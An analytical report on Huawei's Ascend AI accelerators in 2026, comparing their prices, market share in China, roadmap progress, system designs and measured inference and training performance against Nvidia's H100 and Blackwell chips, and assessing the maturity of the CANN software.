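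According to *Huawei-Aktie*, the new price is about $37,300, but Huawei sells the chips in batches of eight or more, and the actual price depends on order size and extras such as networking equipment. Some of the difference from Epoch AI's figure may therefore come from the extras.

The next table divides the reported prices by arithmetic rate and by bandwidth.

| Chip | Price | Per H100-equivalent | Per TB/s of bandwidth |
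|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | $21,000 | $5,100 |
| Ascend 950PR | $12,000 | $24,000 | $7,500 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | $74,000 | $9,300 |
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | $18,000 | $5,000 |

At the September price, the B300's lead in FP4 arithmetic per dollar grows from 3.4 times to 6.3 times, and its bandwidth per dollar goes from equal to nearly double. The 950DT also looks expensive compared with Huawei's other chips. It costs about three times as much as the 950PR but has the same compute dies, so buyers are paying mostly for faster memory. The older 910C is better value than either 950 by both measures, which may help explain why it sold out.

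Huawei can charge a price close to the B200's even if customers don't consider the chips equal, because Nvidia cannot sell Blackwell chips directly in China and buyers can't easily get them. *Huawei-Aktie* relays a warning from the German site ComputerBase that the higher price could encourage more smuggling of Nvidia chips, since even the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outperforms China's newest chips.

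The increase does not seem to have ended demand. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, still planned to install 160,000 950DTs, which would cost about $6 billion at the list price and provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents. McGuire estimated that xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest data centre operating in December 2025, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic rate as H100s. DeepSeek's installation, one of the largest known for Ascend chips, would therefore have less than a third of Colossus's computing power.

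### Does Ascend outsell Nvidia in China?

According to ServerNews, Eric Xu based his claim that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China on data Huawei had obtained itself, and admitted that figures on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* points out that the claim came without sales figures and nobody had independently verified it.

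Other sources disagree about how much Nvidia still sells in China. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and predicted about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware.

IDC estimated that Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 chips in China by June 2026, still more than Huawei. IDC expected the whole market to reach 4.8 million chips that year, and 8% of that would be only 384,000, so Bernstein and IDC must be measuring different things. Bernstein may count revenue, or leave out cheaper and smuggled chips. Huang probably meant only the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese customers.

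Huawei and Nvidia can also rank differently by computing power than by number of chips. At Epoch AI's average of about 0.6 H100-equivalents per chip, the 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in the same six months provide about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would provide only about 100,000 if they were all H20s, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, but 678,000 if they were all H200s. Which company supplied more computing power therefore depends on Nvidia's mix of chips, which is unknown.

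#### How much do the limits on Nvidia explain?

Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US controls. Washington first barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there. By the time the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia did begin shipping H200s, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in its second quarter, ServerNews reports.

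In McGuire's scenario for a more open market, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would provide 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with Huawei's 880,000. Even if Huawei sold every chip it made, it would have only 33% of the two companies' combined sales by number of chips and 23% by computing power.

Chinese buyers' behaviour also suggests that many would still choose Nvidia. In September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Xu's argument for Ascend was that its supply is guaranteed, and he conceded that Chinese chips are less powerful.

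Huawei's growth is only partly due to Nvidia's absence. Its shipments nearly doubled in a year, according to IDC. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand for the 950PR to that release. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, said that software had been the main obstacle and that changes in AI models over the previous 18 months had made developers less dependent on CUDA. DeepSeek's work on tools for Ascend supports this claim, though HiSilicon has a commercial interest in making it.

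Washington's part in Nvidia's decline is hard to separate from Beijing's. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, which would make Beijing's limits partly a response to the American ones. If Ascend leads in China, on the available evidence it does so mainly because the two governments have kept Nvidia from selling freely. Huawei is competitive there because it can deliver chips legally, but its performance is not competitive, and neither is the 950DT's price since the September increase.

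Xu said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because it could not meet demand in China, although it was supplying a limited number of foreign customers. The Straits Times reported that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

### Has Huawei kept to its roadmap?

At its September 2025 conference, Huawei published a schedule for its next chips and the large systems built from them. The table compares that schedule with what had happened by December 2026.

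| Product | Plan in September 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Samples in January; full shipments expected from mid-year |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | On Huawei's cloud from August; volume supply of systems due around the end of the year |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,024 cards shown in July |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Over 520,000 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | Maximum of 256,000 cards |
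| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 960DT due in first quarter of 2027, 960PR in third quarter |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 chips, fourth quarter of 2027 | New system with 4,096 chips announced |

The 950 chips were roughly on time. The 950PR met its launch date if a launch means first deliveries, but most customers had to wait until the second half of the year. The 950DT was available early on Huawei's own cloud, but outside buyers of large systems could still be waiting in 2027.

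#### The large systems

Huawei has been less successful with the systems. A SuperPoD links chips so closely that they can work as one computer, and a SuperCluster joins many SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD that Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 accelerator cards, an eighth of the planned maximum of 8,192, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* in Tom's Hardware. Huawei said in September that the system had entered large-scale commercial use, and *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reported the claim. Huawei did not say how many chips those systems contained, and Tom's Hardware could not find the 8,192-chip version on Huawei's website.

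Huawei could not have built the full SuperCluster on schedule. Converge Digest reported that the original plan called for 64 SuperPoDs with more than 520,000 950DTs, but Epoch AI expected Huawei to make only 320,000 of the chips in 2026. Those would fill 39 full-size SuperPoDs, leaving none for customers who wanted smaller systems. dpa-AFX (2026) reported that by September 2026 the SuperCluster's maximum size had fallen to 256,000 cards, about half the original number.

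#### The Ascend 960

Huawei almost certainly moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, from the fourth quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware and Global Times both report a three-quarter change, and Converge Digest and McGuire recorded the fourth-quarter date in 2025. dpa-AFX gives the earlier date as the third quarter of 2027, which would make the change two quarters, but it may have confused that date with the new one for the 960PR, which is the third quarter.

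The faster schedule also affects forecasts of the gap with Nvidia. McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing more powerful than an H200 until the end of 2027. The 960DT should reach 2 PFLOPS at FP8, about the same as the H200, and have twice the H200's bandwidth. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS at FP4 for Rubin and 2 for the 950. The 960DT's 4 PFLOPS would cut that lead to about 9 times.

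Huawei had not delivered a 960DT by December 2026, so the new date is still a promise. The chip also reportedly depends on foreign memory that Huawei cannot buy legally.

The 960DT would do less for Huawei's total computing power than for its speed per chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the added performance has to come from more silicon in each package. If the chip has twice as much silicon, a wafer supplies half as many chips and the total arithmetic rate stays about the same. Memory does not help either:

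950DT: 1,000 TFLOPS ÷ 144 GB = 6.9 TFLOPS per GB

960DT: 2,000 TFLOPS ÷ 288 GB = 6.9 TFLOPS per GB

A given supply of HBM therefore supports the same amount of computing power in either chip. Huawei still needs more wafers and more memory to produce more computing power in total.

#### From 15,488 chips to 4,096

The planned Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have had 30 exaflops (30,000 PFLOPS) of computing power and 4,460 terabytes of memory, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Divided among 15,488 chips, that is 1.9 PFLOPS and 288 GB each, which matches the 960DT. The chip's specifications have not slipped, but the system that Huawei announced in 2026 has only 26% as many chips. With 960DTs, it would provide:

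4,096 × 2 PFLOPS = 8,192 PFLOPS, or about 8.2 exaflops

That is about as much as Huawei had planned a year earlier for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but with half as many chips. The China technology analyst Rui Ma noted the smaller size, and dpa-AFX reports that it raised questions about Huawei's plans for scaling up. ServerNews calls the new system the Atlas 960E, so it may be an additional model, with the larger one still to come.

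A smaller system may also be more useful per chip. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot connect thousands of chips to one another at full speed. The 8,192-chip design has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each pod and eight pods in total, and data moving between pods shares links that can become congested. Cutting the number of chips reduces the advertised computing power by more than it reduces the work the system can do, especially if the software can't keep most of the traffic local.

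## Judging how Ascend systems perform on real models

A 910C's rated arithmetic speed is 79% of an H100's, and its published results on real language models range from 60% to 90% of an H100's. The newer 950DT does roughly a third as much work as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a DeepSeek model. Nearly all of these results come from Huawei or from DeepSeek, one of Huawei's largest customers, and outsiders have published little that could confirm them.

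### Why peak rates mislead

A chip reaches its peak rate only if its arithmetic units are never idle, but they often have to wait for data. A 910C can do 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.2 trillion bytes a second from memory. To stay fully busy, it has to do about 244 operations for every byte it reads.

Decode for a single user falls far below that. Each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. That is one operation per byte, which would keep the arithmetic units busy at most about 0.4% of the time. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. With 100 requests, the limit rises to about 41%, but each user waits longer for each piece of the answer.

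Large models also run on many chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. A 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 can send data to other chips at 0.4 terabytes per second, an eighth of its memory bandwidth.

Software determines how much of this waiting overlaps with useful work. Epoch AI notes that the choice of serving software can change performance more than tenfold on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days, which is far too quick for new chips to be the cause.

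Huawei's own tests illustrate how much performance is lost between a single operation and a whole model. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, multiplying matrices and doing nothing else used 77% to 83% of a die's peak. DeepSeek-R1, the model in those tests, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), which takes about 74 billion operations. Huawei measured 5,655 prompt tokens a second per chip:

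5,655 × 74 billion = 418 trillion operations a second

The 910C's peak is about 1,504 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. Prefill used about 28% of that, and decode, at 1,943 tokens a second, used about 10%. The H100 results that Huawei chose for comparison are slightly lower, at about 24% and 8%, so low use of the peak rate is normal on Nvidia's chips too.

### CloudMatrix 384 against NVL72

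Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. A CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack.

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues put the CloudMatrix at 300 PFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, "almost double" the NVL72. Their power figures imply a smaller lead. They estimated that the CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power in total and 2.5 times as much per operation:

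4.1 ÷ 2.5 = 1.64 times the NVL72's arithmetic rate

Nvidia's published figure of 180 PFLOPS gives nearly the same ratio, 1.67. The table divides the CloudMatrix's figures by the NVL72's, so a number below 1 means Nvidia is ahead, except in the power row. The link speeds come from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Whole system | Per chip | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate, 16-bit | 1.7 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
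| Memory capacity | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Link speed between chips | 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| Power | 4.1 | 0.77 | – |

The CloudMatrix leads on every system-wide measure but trails on every per-chip and per-watt measure. Patel and colleagues thought its extra power use mattered little in China, which had added an entire US grid's worth of generating capacity since 2011.

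The network makes the larger system useful. All 384 chips can communicate at full speed at the same time, and Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the link speed inside its 72-chip rack, but outside the rack its speed falls to a ninth of that, or 0.1 terabytes per second. The CloudMatrix should therefore compare best with Blackwell systems on jobs that need constant communication among more than 72 chips.

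This network needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which increase power use and can fail. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022, then dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

The comparison also depends on the number format. Blackwell chips can use 4-bit numbers, while the 910C's fastest format is 8-bit integers. An NVL72 with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reaches about 970 PFLOPS at 4 bits, while the CloudMatrix reaches about 580 at 8 bits. For a model that works well at 4 bits, the NVL72 leads by a factor of 1.7, about as much as it trails at 16 bits.

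### The White House finding and the Committee's objection

Bloomberg's December 2025 story on the H200 decision also reported that White House officials had found that the CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as the NVL72. Tom's Hardware described the finding more broadly, writing that Huawei's systems were on par with both the H200 and the NVL72. The H200 comparison overstates the performance of a single 910C, which has only two-thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth.

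Neither account describes a test, so the officials may only have compared specifications. Their conclusion is easy to believe for whole systems, because a CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips as an NVL72 and matches it if each 910C does 19% as much work as a Blackwell chip. According to the specifications, a 910C has 31% of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic rate and 40% of its bandwidth. The conclusion could be wrong for models that run at 4 bits, where the 910C's arithmetic rate is about 11% of a B300's.

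John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, accepted in his letter that the CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 "on a single-server benchmark", but objected that it needs more than five times as many chips. He argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the performance of one system. He cited the article by Patel and colleagues for the benchmark, but its published comparison covers only specifications. The CloudMatrix also consists of 48 servers, not one.

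Still, his main objection is right. The CloudMatrix uses 3,072 stacks of HBM, compared with 576 in an NVL72, and at least four times the area of logic silicon. Those are the parts that Huawei is short of. If all 430,000 of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expected in 2026 went into these systems, they would fill about 1,120:

1,120 × 1.67 = about 1,870 NVL72s, or 135,000 Blackwell chips

That is 2.3% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make that year. McGuire reached a similar conclusion using numbers that favoured Huawei. He calculated that Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

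The performance finding would have mattered much more if Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, as the same officials believed. Three million 910Cs would equal about 940,000 Blackwell chips, or 16% of Nvidia's output. The case for Huawei as a serious rival depended mainly on the output estimate, which was far too high.

### The 60% figure

McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers for the conclusion that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Later in the same essay, he writes that the H100 is "60 percent better", but the first figure implies that it is 67% better.

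He uses the figure to argue that the H200 would help China train models, but the passage does not name the model, the number format or the test. The researchers were more likely describing inference, which means running a finished model. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that DeepSeek had used Chinese chips mainly for inference.

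The number is believable for early software. Given the 910C's 79% on paper, a result of 60% means that it used about three-quarters as much of its peak as the H100:

0.60 ÷ 0.79 = 0.76

A CloudMatrix with the same handicap would still do about 1.27 times the work of an NVL72 at 16 bits, assuming Blackwell chips use as large a share of their peak as H100s do. The 60% figure and the White House finding can therefore both be true.

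### Huawei's serving tests

In June 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company that worked with it on the serving software, published better results for the 910C. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Each prompt was about 4,000 tokens. They compared their results with figures others had published for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, but did not test any Nvidia chips themselves.

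| Chip and software | Who measured it | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, CloudMatrix | Huawei and SiliconFlow | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang | SGLang's developers | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, live service | DeepSeek | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, test run | DeepSeek | 7,839 | 2,325 |

By these figures, a 910C runs at about 90% of the speed of an H100 using SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. It is faster than the H800s in DeepSeek's live service, but that comparison is unfair to Nvidia because real users send prompts of different lengths at irregular times, while Huawei's prompts were uniform.

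The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill rate of 6,688 tokens a second, but this is a projection. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. If the popular experts are on a few chips, the other chips have to wait. The projection assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the work, which Huawei's software did not achieve. On the same assumption, the H100 reaches 7,417 tokens a second, so the 910C still reaches 90% of the H100's rate.

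The decode rate also depends on how often the software guesses tokens correctly. To save time, it guesses one extra token at each step and then checks it. Huawei assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right, which gives an average of 1.7 tokens per step. If only half were right, the average would be 1.5, and the decode rate would fall from 1,943 to about 1,710.

#### Is the 910C more efficient than the H100?

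Huawei also claimed better efficiency than the H100, because the 910C processed 18% more prompt tokens for each unit of peak arithmetic and produced 17% more output tokens. This measure favours chips with a low peak. Decode depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so dividing by bandwidth is fairer:

910C: 1,943 ÷ 3.2 = 607 tokens per second for each TB/s

H100: 2,172 ÷ 3.35 = 648 tokens per second for each TB/s

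The 910C is then about 6% less efficient. Part of the difference may come from each 910C handling 96 requests at once, compared with 128 for each H100.

Huawei's claims about its network have better evidence behind them. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips have to send tokens to the right experts and then collect the results. With 256 participants, collecting the results took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix, where each participant was a single die (half a 910C), and 360 microseconds on a cluster of H800s. Overlapping communication with computation also improved decode by only 6% to 9%, compared with a reported 35% on H100s, because the Ascend chips already spent less time waiting.

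But these H800s communicated over the slower network between servers, so the test does not show how the CloudMatrix compares with an NVL72, in which all 72 chips share Nvidia's fast links.

#### Speed for each user

Decode at 1,943 tokens a second per chip gives each user about 20 tokens a second. Faster answers reduce the total sharply:

| Time per token | Requests at once, per chip | Tokens per second, per chip |
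|---|---|---|
| 49.4 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 24.6 ms | 24 | 974 |
| 14.9 ms | 8 | 538 |

The chip produces 72% fewer tokens in total when each user gets them about three times as fast. Any comparison between chips therefore needs to hold the time per token constant. Huawei's decode comparison does so only roughly, with 49 milliseconds for the 910C and about 56 for the H100.

Converting the model to 8-bit integers did little harm to its answers. Huawei compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own online version on 16 benchmarks. It scored lower on 11, but never by more than 0.8 percentage points.

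### DeepSeek's results on the 950DT

The best evidence from a customer comes from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, along with figures from its live service. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens a second. ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速* reports that each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. DeepSeek described the speed and economics as among the best in the world.

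DeepSeek compared the 950DT with a rival chip that it did not name. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the rival took 205 milliseconds to produce the first token, and the 950DT earned only about 37% as much per hour as the rival. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as an Nvidia Blackwell chip and gives hourly revenue of about €15 for the 950DT and €41 for the Nvidia chip, which is the same ratio.

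Revenue is an unusual measure of performance, but it is useful here because tokens from both chips sell at the same price. The ratio of their revenues therefore reflects how much paid work one chip does relative to the other.

The 277-millisecond wait for the first token is harder to interpret. TecnoAndroid gives the 950DT's prefill rate as 26,030 tokens a second, so one chip would need almost four seconds to read a new prompt of 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek would have to split the prompt across at least 14 chips to read it that fast. More likely, it had already processed most of the prompt and saved the results, as happens when a user continues a long conversation.

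TecnoAndroid also gives separate rates for prefill and decode. In prefill, the 950DT reaches about a third of Blackwell's 77,740 tokens a second. In decode, its rate rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, roughly 30% of a Blackwell chip's rate at the same speed per user. These rates can't come from the same conditions as the revenue comparison, because a mixture of 30% and 33% can't average 37%. The difference may be because the live service gave each user fewer tokens a second than the decode test (138 instead of 212).

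The improvement in decode came from software and from spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had used a rule of thumb that one Blackwell chip was worth four Ascends. If an Ascend delivers 30% of a Blackwell's performance, one Blackwell is worth 3.3 Ascends, or 2.7 when measured by revenue.

Nvidia's chips also gained from better software. In October, DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 an hour for each Nvidia GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The December figures imply about 319 yuan an hour for the Nvidia chip, or about $48 at the exchange rate in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. If the conditions were similar, a Blackwell chip's revenue rose by about a quarter in less than two months.

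The next table compares the measured results with predictions based on the specifications. For the 910C, the arithmetic column uses 16-bit rates in the first row and 8-bit rates in the other two.

| Comparison | Who measured the Ascend chip | Result | Arithmetic on paper | Bandwidth on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and H100, test unknown | DeepSeek (customer) | 60% | 79% | 96% |
| 910C and H100, prefill | Huawei | 90% | 76% | 96% |
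| 910C and H100, decode | Huawei | 89% | 76% | 96% |
| 950DT and Blackwell, prefill | DeepSeek (customer) | 33% | About 20% | 50% |
| 950DT and Blackwell, decode | DeepSeek (customer) | 30% | About 20% | 50% |
| 950DT and Blackwell, live revenue | DeepSeek (customer) | 37% | About 20% | 50% |

Every result except the first lies between the two ratios on paper. Estimates of the 950DT's performance would have been too low if based on arithmetic rates alone and too high if based on bandwidth alone. The first result, 60%, is below both ratios, which suggests that the software was poor or that the model did not suit the chip.

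#### Does the 950DT pay for itself?

TecnoAndroid claims that DeepSeek can recover the cost of its Ascend chips about as quickly as the cost of Nvidia's, because servers are cheaper in China. The September price of the 950DT makes this doubtful:

950DT: 250,000 yuan ÷ 118 yuan an hour = 2,119 hours, or 88 days

B300: 268,000 yuan ($40,000) ÷ 319 yuan an hour = 840 hours, or 35 days

If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI earlier assumed, the time falls to about 47 days. These figures leave out electricity, the rest of the server and idle hours. Lianhe Zaobao points out that DeepSeek has not disclosed what it paid or what the chips cost to run. A Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 for $40,000, so the 950DT may still be its best choice.

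### Are there independent tests?

Outsiders had published almost no comparable speed measurements for Ascend chips by December 2026. The main exception may be an analysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) at SemiAnalysis of how DeepSeek V4 ran on the 950DT when the model came out in April. SemiAnalysis calls the Huawei part of this work a "trace analysis". A trace records which operations a chip performs and how long each takes, so it can show what slows the chip down, but it doesn't rank several chips on the same test.

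The 950DT did not reach Huawei's cloud until August, so the trace presumably came from early hardware. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Ascend, as Shan and colleagues also note, so results for DeepSeek's recent models may make Ascend look better than it would on a model designed only for Nvidia's chips.

Anyone with access to the hardware could test the older 910C more easily, because SGLang's developers publish recommended settings for running DeepSeek V4 Flash on 8 or 16 cards with two dies each. These settings are not an independent test themselves.

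An outsider could not reproduce DeepSeek's live 950DT results from the released code alone. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that a complete online service also needs a system for saving processed prompts, separate groups of chips for the two stages, and load balancing. The outsider would also need similar traffic.

### Training

Training is harder on a system than inference because thousands of chips have to work on the same model for weeks, and one failure can stop all of them. If each of 6,000 chips failed once every five years, for example, the system would have a failure about every seven hours.

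Huawei's Pangu team trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The chips were probably 910Bs, because the team based its simulations on that chip. The system processed 1.46 million tokens a second with a model FLOPs utilisation of 30.0%, meaning that training used 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate.

At that rate, the system would process 126 billion tokens a day, or 10 trillion in 79 days. Large mixture-of-experts models are typically trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

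An earlier version of the setup processed 610,000 tokens a second on about 4,000 chips, with a utilisation of 18.9%. Throughput per chip has since risen by 60%, from 153 to 243 tokens a second. The team overlapped more of the communication with computation, moved some data temporarily to the servers' ordinary memory, and shifted experts between chips to even out the work.

The 30% is difficult to reproduce from the other published numbers. Training usually takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and Pangu Ultra MoE uses 39 billion weights per token:

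6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million = 342 PFLOPS

If that is 30% of the peak, the peak is 1,140 PFLOPS, or 190 TFLOPS per chip. A 910B should have a peak of about 390 TFLOPS, which would put utilisation at only 15%. Slower versions of the chip could explain part of the gap, since CSET found that 910Bs have 20 to 25 working cores. The team may also have counted work that the rule of six leaves out, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones. The increase from 18.9% to 30.0% is more reliable than either number alone, because it matches the increase in tokens per chip.

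Huawei also chose the model to suit the hardware, simulating about 10,000 designs and picking one that ran especially well on Ascend. In the simulations, using 61 layers instead of 66 raised training speed by nearly 15%. An outside developer with an existing model design should expect lower utilisation, at least at first.

#### DeepSeek's failed run

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In December 2025, Moolenaar cited a report that DeepSeek was training its models on smuggled Nvidia chips.

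DeepSeek's failure does not contradict the Pangu result, because Huawei's team knew the hardware and could adapt the model to it, while DeepSeek's software and working methods were built around Nvidia. The failure is more important evidence of whether Ascend can replace Nvidia in China, since most buyers are in DeepSeek's position, but it happened on an older generation of chips and software.

#### Models planned for the Ascend 950

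In November 2026, iXBT reported that DeepSeek planned to try again by pretraining its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model pretrained on Ascend. The report gives no figures for chips, tokens or utilisation.

Huawei said at its September conference that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training on the chip in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. But Eric Xu acknowledged that Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems, so reports that Chinese companies are moving to the 950 should not count as evidence that anyone has trained a leading model on it.

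### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

CANN is the software that lets AI programs run on Ascend chips. It translates a model written in a framework such as PyTorch into instructions for the chip, and includes ready-made code for common operations and for communication between chips. CUDA is the equivalent for Nvidia's GPUs.

Huawei's CANN software and Nvidia's CUDA look similar on a list of features. Huawei claims that moving existing work to Ascend is "almost friction-free", which is hard to believe after the R2 attempt. Epoch AI considers CANN, first released in 2018, years behind CUDA, mostly because it lacks demanding users. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's hardware to its limits and find slow or faulty parts of its software, which Nvidia then fixes, but fewer companies have done this for Huawei.

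Huawei's own tests showed one such weakness. When the number of participants in a communication step rose from 8 to 256, the bandwidth each achieved fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes per second. Huawei left the problem for later work.

The older Ascends were also harder to program, because they lacked the SIMT model that CUDA relies on and that the 950 now supports.

#### What changed in 2026

The biggest change was that DeepSeek began to publish its own tools for Ascend. On 30 September it released code for multiplying matrices and for communication between a model's experts. Both tools closely copy ones it had already published for Nvidia and use matching commands, so developers have less to rewrite. TechRadar's *Huawei y DeepSeek lanzan herramientas de IA de código abierto* argues that the aim was to make switching easier rather than to set speed records.

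DeepSeek also promoted TileLang, a programming language that works on both companies' chips. A developer can write an operation once, and each chipmaker supplies the part that translates it for its own hardware. TileLang had already been public since January 2025, and an Ascend version had existed for a year.

In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program that runs its online services. It supported the Ascend 950 from the start, but DeepSeek published speed tests only for Nvidia chips, and two features that guarantee identical answers to identical inputs worked only on those chips. The December release added the production code for Ascend and results from the live service, which provided evidence that the 950DT could serve large numbers of users.

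The audience for these tools is still small. TechRadar found that the two new collections had hundreds of GitHub stars, a rough sign of developers' interest, while Nvidia's equivalents had thousands. It also noted that DeepSeek ran the September speed tests on prototype hardware that the public could not buy.

Both September tools and the Ascend version of DeepInfer require the Ascend 950, so they don't run on the roughly 1.3 million 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025.
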